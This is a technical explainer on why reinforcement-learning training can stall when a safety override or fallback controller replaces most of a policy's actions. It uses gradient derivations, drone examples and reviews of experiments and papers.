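# Why reinforcement learning stalls under a safety override, and what can be done about it

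## What is a safety override, and what does it mean for training to stall under one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. A safety override is a separate mechanism that checks each action before it takes effect and substitutes another if the first looks unsafe. Engineers add overrides because a program may try unsafe actions while it learns, and because training does not prove that a neural network will behave well in new situations. But an override also changes what the program learns from. If the override replaces nearly every action early in training, the program mostly observes the results of actions it did not choose, and it may not learn enough from them to stop needing correction.

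Some plans for making advanced AI safe rely on this arrangement. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), called for a high-performance policy and a "backup" policy to switch to when safety verification fails. ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained such policies. It explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved so fast that many of the capabilities in question would probably arrive without a dedicated team. The revised thesis (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) moves the £18 million to tools for formal verification and puts cybersecurity first, but it still includes a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller as one kind of system to certify.

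### The learning problem

Take a drone that delivers parcels in a city, much like the example that Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use. The *state* is the drone's situation at one moment: position, speed, wind, battery charge, nearby buildings. The *action* is the velocity that the software commands for the next step. After each step comes a *reward*, a number that the designer has tied to the task, say +100 for a delivery and −1 for every second in the air. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the flight, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

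return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A *policy*, written π, is the learned rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters to increase the expected return.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) gives the standard definitions of two further quantities. The value v^π(s) is the expected return when the drone starts in state s and follows π from there. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a, regardless of what π would choose, and follows π afterwards. The exact values are unknown, so the learning algorithm estimates them from experience, and a learned estimate of either one is called a *critic*. The difference Q^π(s, a) − v^π(s) measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour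 in state s.

The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise the expected return. An algorithm estimates it from sampled flights. Roughly, if swinging left around a tower led to a higher return than the critic predicted, the update makes swinging left more probable in that state, and less probable if the return was lower. Because the estimate depends on seeing what actions lead to, the policy has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions it currently gives a low probability. *On-policy* methods learn only from actions that the current policy chose, while *off-policy* methods can also use actions from another source, such as an older version of the policy or a hand-written controller.

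### What an override does to an action

The drone also has a *fallback*, a trusted controller that takes over when the learned policy is not allowed to act. Here, the fallback makes the drone hover. The policy chooses the *proposed action*, the *override rule* determines the *executed action*, and the motors carry it out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, defines such a mechanism as a function that takes the state and the desired input and returns the actual input. Its first aim is to keep the system safe. Subject to that, it keeps the actual input as close as possible to the desired one. The *acceptance rate*, p, is the share of steps on which the proposed action is executed unchanged.

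In this definition, a state is safe only if some available control can still prevent harm. Hobbs and colleagues count a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour as already unsafe, even though it has not hit anything, because no available control will stop it in time. An override therefore has to step in well before the harm. The drone may start hovering while the nearest building is still some way off, so the policy never experiences the crash from which it could have learned what was wrong with its proposal.

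The guarantee also holds for any primary controller, so a correct override keeps a network with random parameters as safe as a skilled one. This makes it conceivable to train on real hardware, but it also means that a policy can have a clean safety record without having learned anything.

Overrides differ in what they do with a proposed action they reject. The bluntest kind switches to another controller. In the Simplex architecture, a long-standing design in control engineering, a monitor watches an unverified controller and switches to a certified backup when it predicts a loss of safety. The F-16 fighter has a system of this general type that takes over from a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the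 aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Switching can also be learned. In Recovery RL, as Malaniya and colleagues describe it, a safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the proposed action will lead to a violation, and a separate recovery policy acts whenever that estimate exceeds a threshold.

A *shield* blocks actions that violate a formal safety specification. Building one requires a model of the environment. The calculation works backwards from the states that count as violations, adding every state from which the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does, and repeats until there are no more states to add. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone on a grid of city blocks, where wind can push it north-east. One cell next to a building is dangerous because the wind can carry the drone into the building whether it flies north or east,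 so the shield must stop the drone from entering that cell. A probabilistic shield is more lenient and permits an action if the chance of a violation is below a set threshold.

Learning depends on when the shield acts. It can act before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions. Every pick then goes through, so p is 1 by construction, although the list may be short. The shield can also act after the choice, by overwriting an unsafe proposal with a safe action. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a naive version of overwriting can slow exploration and break the link between an action and its reward, since the reward belongs to an action the policy did not propose.

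The gentlest kind, a *safety filter*, corrects the proposal, usually to the nearest safe action. A common construction uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write the filter as a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖ã − a‖² over ã, subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

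Here a is the proposed action, ã is the executed one, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The constraint limits how fast the margin can shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. Suppose h is the drone's distance from a wall in metres, α(h) = 0.5h, and the drone can change its velocity instantly. Two metres from the wall, it may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes 4 metres per second towards the wall and 3 along it, the filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 1 and leaves the speed along it unchanged. It would also cut a proposed 2 or 3 metres per second towards the wall to 1, so with the same speed along the wall, all three proposals give the learner the same outcome. This problem is called action aliasing.

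Real systems mix these types. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a method for training robot policies, searches for a certified action close to the proposed one and switches to the fallback if the search fails. When an override corrects actions, the acceptance rate p is not very informative without the size of the corrections. Under a switching rule, p = 0 means that the policy never acts, but a filter that trims every action by one per cent also has p = 0 and leaves the policy almost entirely in control.

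### Training and deployment, with and without the override

An engineer can apply the override during training, during deployment, in both or in neither, which gives four combinations.

| Training | Deployment | Does the policy meet new conditions at deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| No override | No override | No |
| No override | Override | Yes: interventions lead to states it has not seen |
| Override | Same override | No |
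| Override | No override | Yes: its unsafe proposals now take effect |

Adding the override only at deployment is the simplest option in engineering terms. The wrapper that Malaniya and colleagues propose works this way: it takes a finished policy and its critic, and picks between policy and fallback at each step without altering the training code. (Their fallback serves to bring the system to a goal and keep it there, so an override need not be about avoiding harm.)

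Huang and colleagues show how much the mismatch can hurt performance. They trained robot-arm policies to imitate human demonstrations, then put obstacles across the usual path and switched on a safety filter only at test time. The filter steered the arm around the obstacles and into positions the demonstrations had never covered, from which the policy had not learned to finish the task. In the most extreme case, the rate of safe successes was 0%, and it rose to 90% when the researchers used the same demonstration budget for more varied routes. Because this is imitation learning, with no reward or policy gradient, it is not evidence about stalled training. It does isolate the mismatch, because the researchers kept the filter the same and changed only which states the policy had seen.

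The opposite case, training with an override and deploying without one, can go wrong if the policy relies on the override. A drone that always flies straight at buildings in training, because the override always stops it, will crash on its first flight without one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) addresses this by penalising proposals that trigger the backup policy, to discourage the learner from making them. In its experiments, the method broke safety constraints far less often during training than standard alternatives, and the resulting policy could run safely without the backup. The mismatch can therefore be treated, at least where the policy learns from the penalty what the override was preventing.

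Keeping the same override throughout avoids both problems. The override then acts as part of the environment, so the policy learns that the drone slows down near a wall. *Turning Safety into Competence* calls using one filter in both phases critical, because the policy experiences the consequences of interventions while it can still adapt, and learns task strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. *FAITH* (2026), another method that trains through a filter, makes a similar case, but its filter is also learning, so the override stays only approximately the same over training.

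The drawback is that the policy has to do all its learning under the override, including at the start, when nearly everything it proposes may be unacceptable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that hard constraints during training are "commonly understood to negatively interfere with the learning process", but disputes that they make the best achievable policy worse. That leaves open how quickly training reaches that policy, or whether it does so in a practical amount of training.

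### Gridlock

*Gridlock* is the state in which the override rejects a policy's actions because the policy is poor, and those rejections keep the policy from improving. The name is uncommon, and papers tend to describe the problem as either excessive intervention or lost gradient, each of which is only half of the loop.

Both halves of the definition are causal claims that can be checked. If the policy's lack of skill causes the rejections, then a more skilled policy under the same rule would have more of its actions accepted. If the rejections prevent improvement, then the same algorithm with the same amount of experience would improve the policy once its proposed actions were carried out. The second check is dangerous on a real drone but easy in a simulator. It must hold the amount of experience fixed because, as Könighofer and colleagues note, algorithms that converge without a shield also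 converge with one if the shield's corrections do not change over time. In theory, then, a stall of this kind need not be permanent, only longer than the training budget allows.

The average acceptance rate, p, can fail to reveal gridlock. Suppose the override accepts every proposal over open ground, where the drone takes 95% of its steps, but rejects every proposal in the one narrow street that leads to the customer. Overall p is 0.95, yet the policy learns nothing about the street. The return can also mislead. If the fallback is hovering, a policy in gridlock gets a low return and the failure is obvious. But a fallback that completes deliveries slowly produces a respectable return from the first day, which then stays flat.

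A fallback that is merely too cautious produces a different pattern. Suppose the drone hovers for ten seconds after each intervention when one second would be enough. Each intervention wastes time and lowers the return, but between interventions the policy still acts, sees the results and improves, so p climbs. An override rule that is too strict causes a different problem. If the rule rejects any action within 20 metres of a building and the drone has to deliver to a building, an expert pilot would do no better than a beginner. The first check fails, and more training cannot help until someone changes the rule.

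Ordinary sparse reward is harder to tell apart from gridlock. If the only reward is for a completed delivery, a beginner that wanders about the city will almost never receive it, and learning stalls even without an override. The second check identifies this case, because learning still stalls when every proposal is executed. The two problems can also make each other worse. Suppose the battery lasts 200 steps, the customer is 50 moves away, and each rejected proposal means one step of hovering. At p = 0.1 the drone makes about 20 moves per flight, so it would practically never arrive even if every accepted move pointed the right way. Without the override it would have 200 moves, and a beginner might reach the customer by luck. An experiment that reports a stall on a sparse-reward task therefore needs a comparison run without the override to show whether the override caused the stall.

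## Why does the learning signal shrink when the fallback acts most of the time?

A single-decision problem shows most of the mechanism behind gridlock. Suppose the drone makes one choice per flight, collects the return and starts again from the same place. The policy proposes action a with probability π(a). The override accepts actions in a set A and replaces any other action with the fallback, so the acceptance rate p is the sum of π(a) over the actions in A. Let q(a) be the expected return from executing a, and q_b the expected return from the fallback.

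### The gradient for one decision

The drone gets the fallback's return with probability 1 − p. With every sum running over A, the expected return of policy and override together is

J = Σ π(a) q(a) + (1 − p) q_b

Because p is itself the sum of π(a), the terms in q_b can move inside:

J = q_b + Σ π(a) (q(a) − q_b)

Training changes the policy's parameters, and only π depends on them. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), so

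∇J = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) (q(a) − q_b)

Dividing π(a) by p gives the probability of a among the accepted proposals. The same gradient is therefore

∇J = p × average over accepted actions of [∇log π(a) × (q(a) − q_b)]

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(a) makes action a more probable. The average weights each direction by how much better or worse the accepted action does than the fallback. The gradient is that average multiplied by p, so at p = 0.02 it is a fiftieth of the average.

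Rejected proposals drop out of the formula because they all earn q_b. The algorithm can use them to estimate the fallback's value, but not to rank them against each other. For example, a slightly hasty turn and a dive at a wall earn the same return once the override has replaced them.

The effect is easy to see with a *softmax* policy, which gives each action an adjustable number, its logit, and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. In a bandit, a problem with only one state, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to an action's logit is the action's probability times its reward minus the policy's average reward, with the subtraction done first (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*). Suppose two actions pass the override, a careful turn worth 10 and a detour worth 4, and the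 fallback is worth 5. The policy mostly proposes a dash between the buildings, which would end in a crash worth −100 if the override didn't always reject it.

| Action | Probability | Return if executed | Push on the logit with the override | Push on the logit without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful turn | 0.01 | 10 | +0.050 | +1.08 |
| Detour | 0.01 | 4 | −0.010 | +1.02 |
| Dash | 0.98 | −100 | −0.039 | −2.10 |

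The override makes the push towards the careful turn about 22 times weaker. The policy proposes the turn equally often in both columns, so the difference comes from how the turn's reward compares with the policy's average. Without the override, 98% of flights end in a crash, and each crash pushes the policy away from the dash. With the override, those flights earn 5, almost exactly the policy's average of 5.04, so they barely push it away. The push towards the detour becomes a push away from it, because a detour earns more than a crash but less than the fallback. A fallback worth 9 would weaken the signal further, because the careful turn would earn only 1 more.

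### Few accepted steps in a batch

An algorithm estimates the gradient from samples, so p also determines how much data the algorithm has. A batch of 2,048 steps at p = 0.02 holds about 41 accepted steps. An average over 41 independent samples is about seven times as noisy as an average over 2,048, and the drone would have to fly 102,400 steps to collect 2,048 accepted steps. If one in ten accepted proposals is good, about four of the 41 are good.

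The algorithm can keep the update from shrinking, but it can't recover the lost data. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over when the robot's height or tilt strays too far from an upright stance. It divides the summed gradient terms by the number of steps on which the policy acted, instead of by all steps. As the batch grows, the result converges on a positive multiple of the true gradient, so the update no longer shrinks in proportion to p. This also increases the noise. *SafeExplorer* relies on a gradually widening safe region to keep the number of usable steps large.

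The learning signal shrinks far more when a reward depends on an unbroken run of accepted steps. Suppose the drone has to cross ten cells of a windy street, and after any rejected proposal it hovers while the wind carries it back to the start. If the override accepts each proposal independently with probability p, an attempt succeeds with probability p¹⁰ at best, when every accepted move goes the right way. That is about one in three at p = 0.9, one in 1,024 at p = 0.5, and one in ten billion at p = 0.1.

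### Rules that look only at the state

Some overrides take control whenever the system enters certain states, regardless of the proposed action. *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2024) uses such a rule for communication networks, where a controller decides which links transmit waiting packets. Queues can grow without limit, and a neural network tends to choose badly in states unlike those it has seen, which makes the queues even longer. The rule therefore lets the neural network act only inside a bounded region of states, outside which a classical scheduling method that keeps the queues stable takes over.

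Let I(s) be 1 in states where the fallback acts and 0 elsewhere. Wigmore and colleagues prove that the gradient is

∇J = average over visited states and actions of [(1 − I(s)) Q(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)]

The algorithm minimises a long-run average cost, so it moves against this gradient. An overridden state contributes exactly zero to it. The fallback still affects the gradient because Q is the value of the policy and fallback acting together, and because the fallback helps determine which states the system visits.

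Daneshmand and colleagues reach the equivalent result for whole trajectories. The probability of a flight is a product of factors for the starting state, the environment's responses, the policy's choices and the fallback's choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to the policy's parameters removes every term that does not contain them, leaving only the steps on which the policy acted. The argument does not use the fallback's action probabilities, so it also covers a fallback that always takes the same action in a given state. It holds only if the fallback and the set of overridden states stay fixed while the policy's parameters change.

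The zero is correct because in an overridden state, a perfect proposal and a reckless one lead to the same executed action. From the steps before it enters the narrow street, the policy can learn that turning in leads to a delay. It can't learn how to fly through, because the override rejects everything it proposes there. Since a neural network uses the same weights in all states, training in other states still changes its proposals for the street, but without feedback on whether they are improving.

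Methods with continuous actions often compute the gradient differently. They multiply the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the executed action by the effect of the policy's parameters on that action. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that once a hard switch has triggered, the executed action no longer depends on the policy. The second term is then zero, and the policy gets little indication of how to avoid the next intervention.

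Treating the override as part of the environment and training the critic on proposed actions does not solve this. In a given state, all rejected proposals lead to the same fallback action (action aliasing), so an accurate critic gives them the same value and its slope is again zero. A policy that samples its proposals at random can still discover the boundary between rejected and accepted actions when the override happens to accept one. An override that corrects actions instead of replacing them may also preserve some of the gradient.

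### How long the slow start lasts

A policy with one parameter, θ, shows how the factor p slows learning over time. The policy either acts, which the override accepts, or defers to the fallback. It acts with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Deferring has an expected return of q_b, and acting adds a constant D, so the policy's expected return is q_b + pD. The derivative of this return with respect to θ is D p(1 − p).

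Gradient flow is the idealised version of training in which the updates are infinitely small and the gradient is exact. Under it, θ changes at the rate D p(1 − p). A change in θ in turn moves p by only p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = D p² (1 − p)²

Integrating from a starting value p₀ up to p = 0.5 gives the time

t = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / D

The time required is about 13/D from p₀ = 0.1, 108/D from p₀ = 0.01, and 1,013/D from p₀ = 0.001. With D = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the 108 time units from p₀ = 0.01 correspond to roughly 10,800 updates. For small p₀, the time grows roughly as 1/p₀, so a policy that starts with a tenth of the acceptance rate needs about ten times as long.

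The policy makes little visible progress for most of the time it takes to reach p = 0.5. If p starts at 0.01, it is still about 0.02 halfway through, and reaching 0.1 takes 88% of the time. An engineer who stopped training at the halfway point would conclude that the policy had stalled, although it was on its way to acting on every step.

Part of the delay arises because the ordinary policy gradient measures the size of an update by how far the parameters move. The natural policy gradient instead measures it by how much the action probabilities change. In this model, that cancels the factor p(1 − p) and moves θ at the constant rate D, so p rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in time 4.6/D instead of 108/D. This calculation also assumes an exact gradient. With samples, the algorithm would have to estimate D from the few steps on which the policy acted.

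### When acting is worse than deferring

In the same model, D is negative when accepted actions are on average worse than the fallback. This is plausible early in training, since engineers usually design the fallback with care and an untrained policy's accepted actions may be aimless. Every update then lowers p, so the policy is overridden more often. Starting from 0.5, p falls to 0.1 after about 13/|D| time units and to 0.01 after about 108/|D|.

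For a policy with nothing else to adjust, this is the right response. It becomes a problem when some accepted actions are good and others bad, but a shared parameter raises or lowers all their probabilities together. Suppose nine accepted actions each score 2 less than the fallback and a tenth scores 10 more. If the policy picks among them evenly, acting scores 0.8 less than the fallback on average, so a shared "act or defer" parameter moves towards deferring, even though the tenth action is much better than the fallback. A neural network has no parameter with exactly that role, but its shared weights can have a similar effect.

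Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse a closely related problem in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. Their language models choose the fallback themselves, for example by answering that they do not know, so no outside mechanism overrides them. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and c for a fallback, where c is between 0 and 1. If a model succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, its average reward for attempting is s, which differs from the fallback reward by s − c. At s = 0.2 and c = 0.4, attempting earns 0.2 less on average than the fallback, so training pushes the model towards the fallback.

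Arora and colleagues also prove that as one outcome's probability approaches 1, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the total probability of the other outcomes. If the outcome is falling back, that total corresponds to p. The proof covers any softmax policy, including a language model, as long as the gradients of its logits stay bounded. In a maze task with a safe square, two standard algorithms collapsed into always falling back.

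Giving every action its own logit helps, but the policy can still move the wrong way at first. Suppose the policy proposes the forbidden dash with probability 0.9, poor permitted actions with probability 0.099 and a good permitted action with probability 0.001. The poor actions return 2 less than the fallback, and the good one returns 10 more. The policy's average return is then 0.188 below the fallback's. Proposing the dash gets the fallback's return, which is above that average, so training raises the dash's logit. If we treat the poor actions as a single action, the dash's logit rises about 17 times as fast as the good action's, and both the acceptance rate and the probability of the good action fall.

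*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) calls this *self-trapping*. Under gradient flow, each action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The best action has a large advantage but hardly any probability, so its logit barely moves. The dominant action has nearly all the probability, and any worse action lowers the average, which gives the dominant action a positive advantage.

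For three actions with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, and a policy that nearly always picks the second, the best action's logit rises faster than the second's only if

π(1)/π(3) ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

An override turns the one-decision problem into a bandit of this kind, in which rejected actions give a reward of q_b. Suppose the best permitted action is worth 1, a poor permitted action 0.1, and the fallback 0.9. The good action must then be at least four times as probable as the poor one before its logit rises faster than the rejected action's. If the fallback is worth only 0.2, the good action needs only a sixteenth of the poor action's probability. A better fallback therefore widens the range of policies under which the rejected action's logit rises faster than the good action's, and it also reduces the gain from each good action.

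### Reaching the optimum eventually

If a policy has a separate logit for every action in every state and the algorithm knows the exact gradient, the trap is temporary. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that such a *tabular* policy converges to the optimum, but they gave no rate for plain softmax policy gradient. The guarantee requires that training can start in every state. As with shields, it still holds under a fixed override that replaces actions, provided that a state-based rule leaves the policy in charge wherever training starts. The optimum is then the best return achievable with the override in place.

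Mei and colleagues showed that, for a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the best reward after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point during training. They also showed that the inequality behind this bound must depend on the best action's probability, because a low probability can make the gradient small while the policy is still far from optimal. If c is 0.001, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 only after ten million updates. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for K actions, the bound is 5K²/t, which for three actions reaches the same level after 450 updates.

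Small differences in the policy's starting probabilities can greatly affect how fast it learns. In one of Mei and Osband's examples, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 94% of its probability on the worst action. With 5% on the best action and 1% on the second-best, it converges quickly. With those two percentages swapped, it first drifts towards the second-best action, and they report that it needs more than 7,000 updates to escape.

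Learning can be much slower in problems with many states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs an example with at most three actions per state, in which the policy starts with equal probabilities and every state is equally likely as a starting point. The key states form a chain. Apart from constant factors, the number of updates needed to learn each one is at least the number needed for the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates, the state two places later would take at least about 32,000, and the state four places later at least about 5.6 million. The total number of updates grows faster than exponentially with the horizon, the number of future steps that matter to the return.

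Li and colleagues designed this as a worst case, and it contains no override, so it does not show that overridden policies usually take this long. Li and colleagues contrast plain softmax policy gradient with the natural policy gradient, whose known bound on the number of updates does not grow with the number of states. They suggest that this helps explain why proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm related to the natural policy gradient, works well in practice. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted PPO.

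Mei and Osband propose a different change to the update. Their method multiplies each action's term by a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 for actions that are both rare and worse than average and close to 1 for actions that are rare and clearly better. This weakens the poor actions that hold the policy in place. In the limiting version, which drops all worse-than-average actions, the time to escape is at most

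(4K / (Δ ε₀)) × log(π₀(j) / π₀(1))

where j is the dominant action, action 1 is the best, Δ is the difference between their rewards, and ε₀ is the initial probability of everything other than j. The bound applies close to the trap, when the best action has at least a 1/K share of ε₀.

Mei and Osband emphasise that the time grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two starting probabilities. But if j is an action that the override rejects, then ε₀ is the acceptance rate, and the bound still contains a factor of 1/p. The new weights remove the pull in the wrong direction, but learning still starts slowly. Mei and Osband also give an example in which the method gets stuck at a suboptimal policy because states share parameters. In their tests on recognising handwritten digits, however, a shared network still recovered from bad starts faster with the method than with ordinary policy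 gradient.

All these results assume exact gradients. When gradients are estimated from samples, an action with probability 0.001 appears on average about twice in a batch of 2,048 proposals, and some batches will not contain it.

### Fallbacks that keep control

The overrides described so far hand control back as soon as they can, but a *latching* override leaves the fallback in charge once it has triggered. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the baseline controller in the traditional Simplex design "remains in control forever" after a switch. Their own design adds a way to switch back. Sometimes switching back is impossible, as with the six-rotor drone in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020), whose recovery controller turns off the thrust and opens a parachute.

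Lazarus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the switch, not the flight controller, but they ran into the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning usually explores by taking occasional random actions, and here a single random choice to open the parachute ends the mission. Episodes last hundreds or thousands of steps, and even a 1% chance of opening the parachute at each step leaves less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 steps. Training therefore rarely includes the reward for finishing.

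While a policy is in training, latching drives the acceptance rate p well below the share of proposals that would pass if each were judged separately. Suppose each flight lasts 200 steps, and u is the chance that the override accepts a proposal while the policy is still in control. At u = 0.99, the policy controls about 86 steps per flight on average, so p is only 0.43. At u = 0.02, a batch of 2,048 steps contains about ten flights and an average of 0.2 accepted steps, or one every five batches. Without latching, each batch would contain about 41.

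The accepted steps also come mostly from the start of the flight. At u = 0.95, the policy is still in control at step 100 in only 0.6% of flights, so it gets almost no training on the later parts of the task. Steps after the switch add nothing to the gradient because the policy's proposals no longer affect anything, just as under a rule that depends only on the state.

Fallbacks that keep control for a limited time lie in between. If each step under the policy has a chance h of triggering an intervention that lasts k steps, the policy controls a fraction 1/(1 + hk) of the steps in a long flight. With h = 0.1, that fraction is 91% when interventions last one step and 17% when they last 50.

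Latching can also turn a slow start into a permanent trap. Suppose that a delivery takes ten accepted moves and earns 100, that each accepted move costs 1, and that a rejected proposal opens the parachute, which ends the flight and earns nothing. If one shared parameter sets the same acceptance probability u for every step, the expected return is

J(u) = 100u¹⁰ − (u + u² + … + u¹⁰)

This is 90 at u = 1, about −0.9 at u = 0.5, and 0 at u = 0, where the parachute opens immediately. The slope is negative for u below about 0.55, so a policy that starts at 0.5 learns to open the parachute sooner, while one that starts at 0.6 learns to deliver. More training does not get the first policy to deliver, because u = 0 is a local optimum.

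Suppose the fallback instead hovers for one step, with a penalty of 1, and then returns control. With an unlimited battery, the expected return becomes 100 − 10/u, which rises with u everywhere, so the trap disappears. Each accepted move now saves an average of 1/u steps, so it is worth more when acceptance is rarer. This compensates for the factor p until the battery limit or the discount factor caps the saving.

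A designer can also use something like latching on purpose. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) train the policy in simulation, on a model learned from real experience. A simulated flight ends when the fallback would take over, and the policy receives a deliberately low estimate of the fallback's remaining return as its final reward. This builds the comparison with q_b into the task, so the policy has a reason to avoid the fallback wherever it can do better. The low estimate also makes acting look more attractive than it would against the fallback's true value, which works against the drift towards deferring. Since the policy practises in simulation, ending a flight early wastes some computation rather than a real mission.

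## Does training under an override stall in experiments?

None of the experiments below shows full gridlock, in which a policy stays poor because it is overridden. In some, learning starts slowly. In others, the policy abandons a task for an easy fallback, or the override makes learning faster.

### Slow starts that end

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained policies under a switching override in two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole while driving to a target position, and in the other, a drone has to fly to a target point. Both systems are unstable, so random actions soon lead to failure. The researchers first trained a safety policy for at least 2 million steps, then froze it and used it as the fallback for a second policy. The second policy started from random parameters and had to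 learn to reach the targets.

Their override rule uses the worst 10% of predicted outcomes to estimate how many steps the safety policy would need to return the system to a safe region. In the best CartPole setting, the safety policy takes over when this estimate exceeds 70 steps and hands back control when it falls below 30. It also takes over when the system is likely to come close to a hard limit, such as the end of the track.

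At first, the safety policy generated a large majority of the steps because it had to make up for the second policy's random behaviour. The second policy's share rose as it improved, so the acceptance rate started low and climbed. The paper describes this change in words but gives no numbers for it.

They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that can also learn from the fallback's steps. But learning from another policy's actions can make the critic overestimate values. To update its estimate for a stored step, the critic adds the reward to the discounted value of what the current policy would do next. If the stored data contain mostly the safety policy's actions, the critic has to extrapolate the value of that next action. Some of these estimates are too high, and training steers the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. Normally, the policy would take such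 an action and the poor result would correct the estimate, but this can't happen if the override rejects the action.

As a defence, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues used SAC-N, which takes the lowest estimate from N critics instead of the usual two. The critics start from different parameters, so their estimates tend to be close for familiar actions and far apart for unfamiliar ones. If the estimates for an untried action range from 0.2 to 0.9, the algorithm uses 0.2. The ablation study varied the safety critics and the switching thresholds but not the number of critics, so it does not show how much this defence helped.

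On CartPole, the policy trained under the override reached about 70% of targets, compared with 98% for ordinary SAC without an override. On the drone, the two performed almost equally well, though results under the override varied more. The CartPole gap is weak evidence of a stall because the override keeps the cart away from the ends of the track, where some targets lie, so even an expert policy would miss them. The two setups also used different numbers of critics.

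Stricter thresholds reduced success further. With both thresholds set to 30 steps, CartPole training had no failures, but the policy reached few targets. Either training stalled or the strict thresholds put most targets out of reach. One test would be to run the policy trained with the looser thresholds under the strict ones. If it reached more targets than the policy trained under the strict thresholds, those thresholds alone would not explain the low success.

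Learning also started slowly in an older experiment on real hardware. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), a four-rotor drone began learning in mid-air with a completely untrained controller for vertical flight. The override had to keep it between the floor and a ceiling 2.8 metres up. The override intervened continually at first, which slowed on-policy learning, but within 60 seconds the drone was roughly following its reference height. The algorithm was tuning the gains of a feedback controller, which is a much smaller problem than training a neural network.

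### Policies that learn to give up

Training collapses most clearly in SafeMaze, a maze task that Arora and colleagues built to study fallbacks. A policy has 50 steps to reach the goal in a 15-by-15 grid, or it can take a clear passage to a nearby safe square. As before, reaching the goal earns 1 and taking the fallback, here the safe square, earns c. Hitting a wall or running out of time is an error and earns 0. The policy is a small neural network that had already practised both routes, and it solved roughly one maze in five at the start of training.

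The researchers trained it with two policy-gradient methods that are common for language models, GRPO and RLOO. With c = 0.4, both reached a 100% fallback rate within a few updates and stopped solving mazes. A sweep of c with RLOO gave the pattern that the difference between the success rate and c would predict:

| Reward for the safe square | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | It stopped using the fallback and kept making many errors |
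| 0.2 | It still solved some mazes but soon plateaued, mostly falling back |
| 0.3 or more | It always took the fallback |

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, did not help. Most runs still collapsed to the fallback, and the strongest bonus made RLOO collapse to errors instead.

Their remedy, GracefulRL, changes the objective. If p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of error, it maximises

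(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

The gradient of log p_S is the gradient of p_S divided by p_S. Dividing by p_S cancels the factor that makes the ordinary gradient vanish when success is rare. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient of log p_S does not vanish as the policy gets closer to always falling back, as long as some change in the parameters would still make success more likely.

Suppose the policy tries one maze 64 times with c = 0.4, and gets one success, 60 fallbacks and three errors. The average reward is 0.391. Each fallback earns 0.4, slightly above average, so the ordinary update makes falling back more likely. GracefulRL instead divides 0.6 among the successes and 0.4 among all attempts that did not end in error. Ignoring a small smoothing constant, the success gets 0.607, each fallback 0.007 and each error 0, for an average of 0.016. Fallbacks are now below average,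 so the update makes them less likely.

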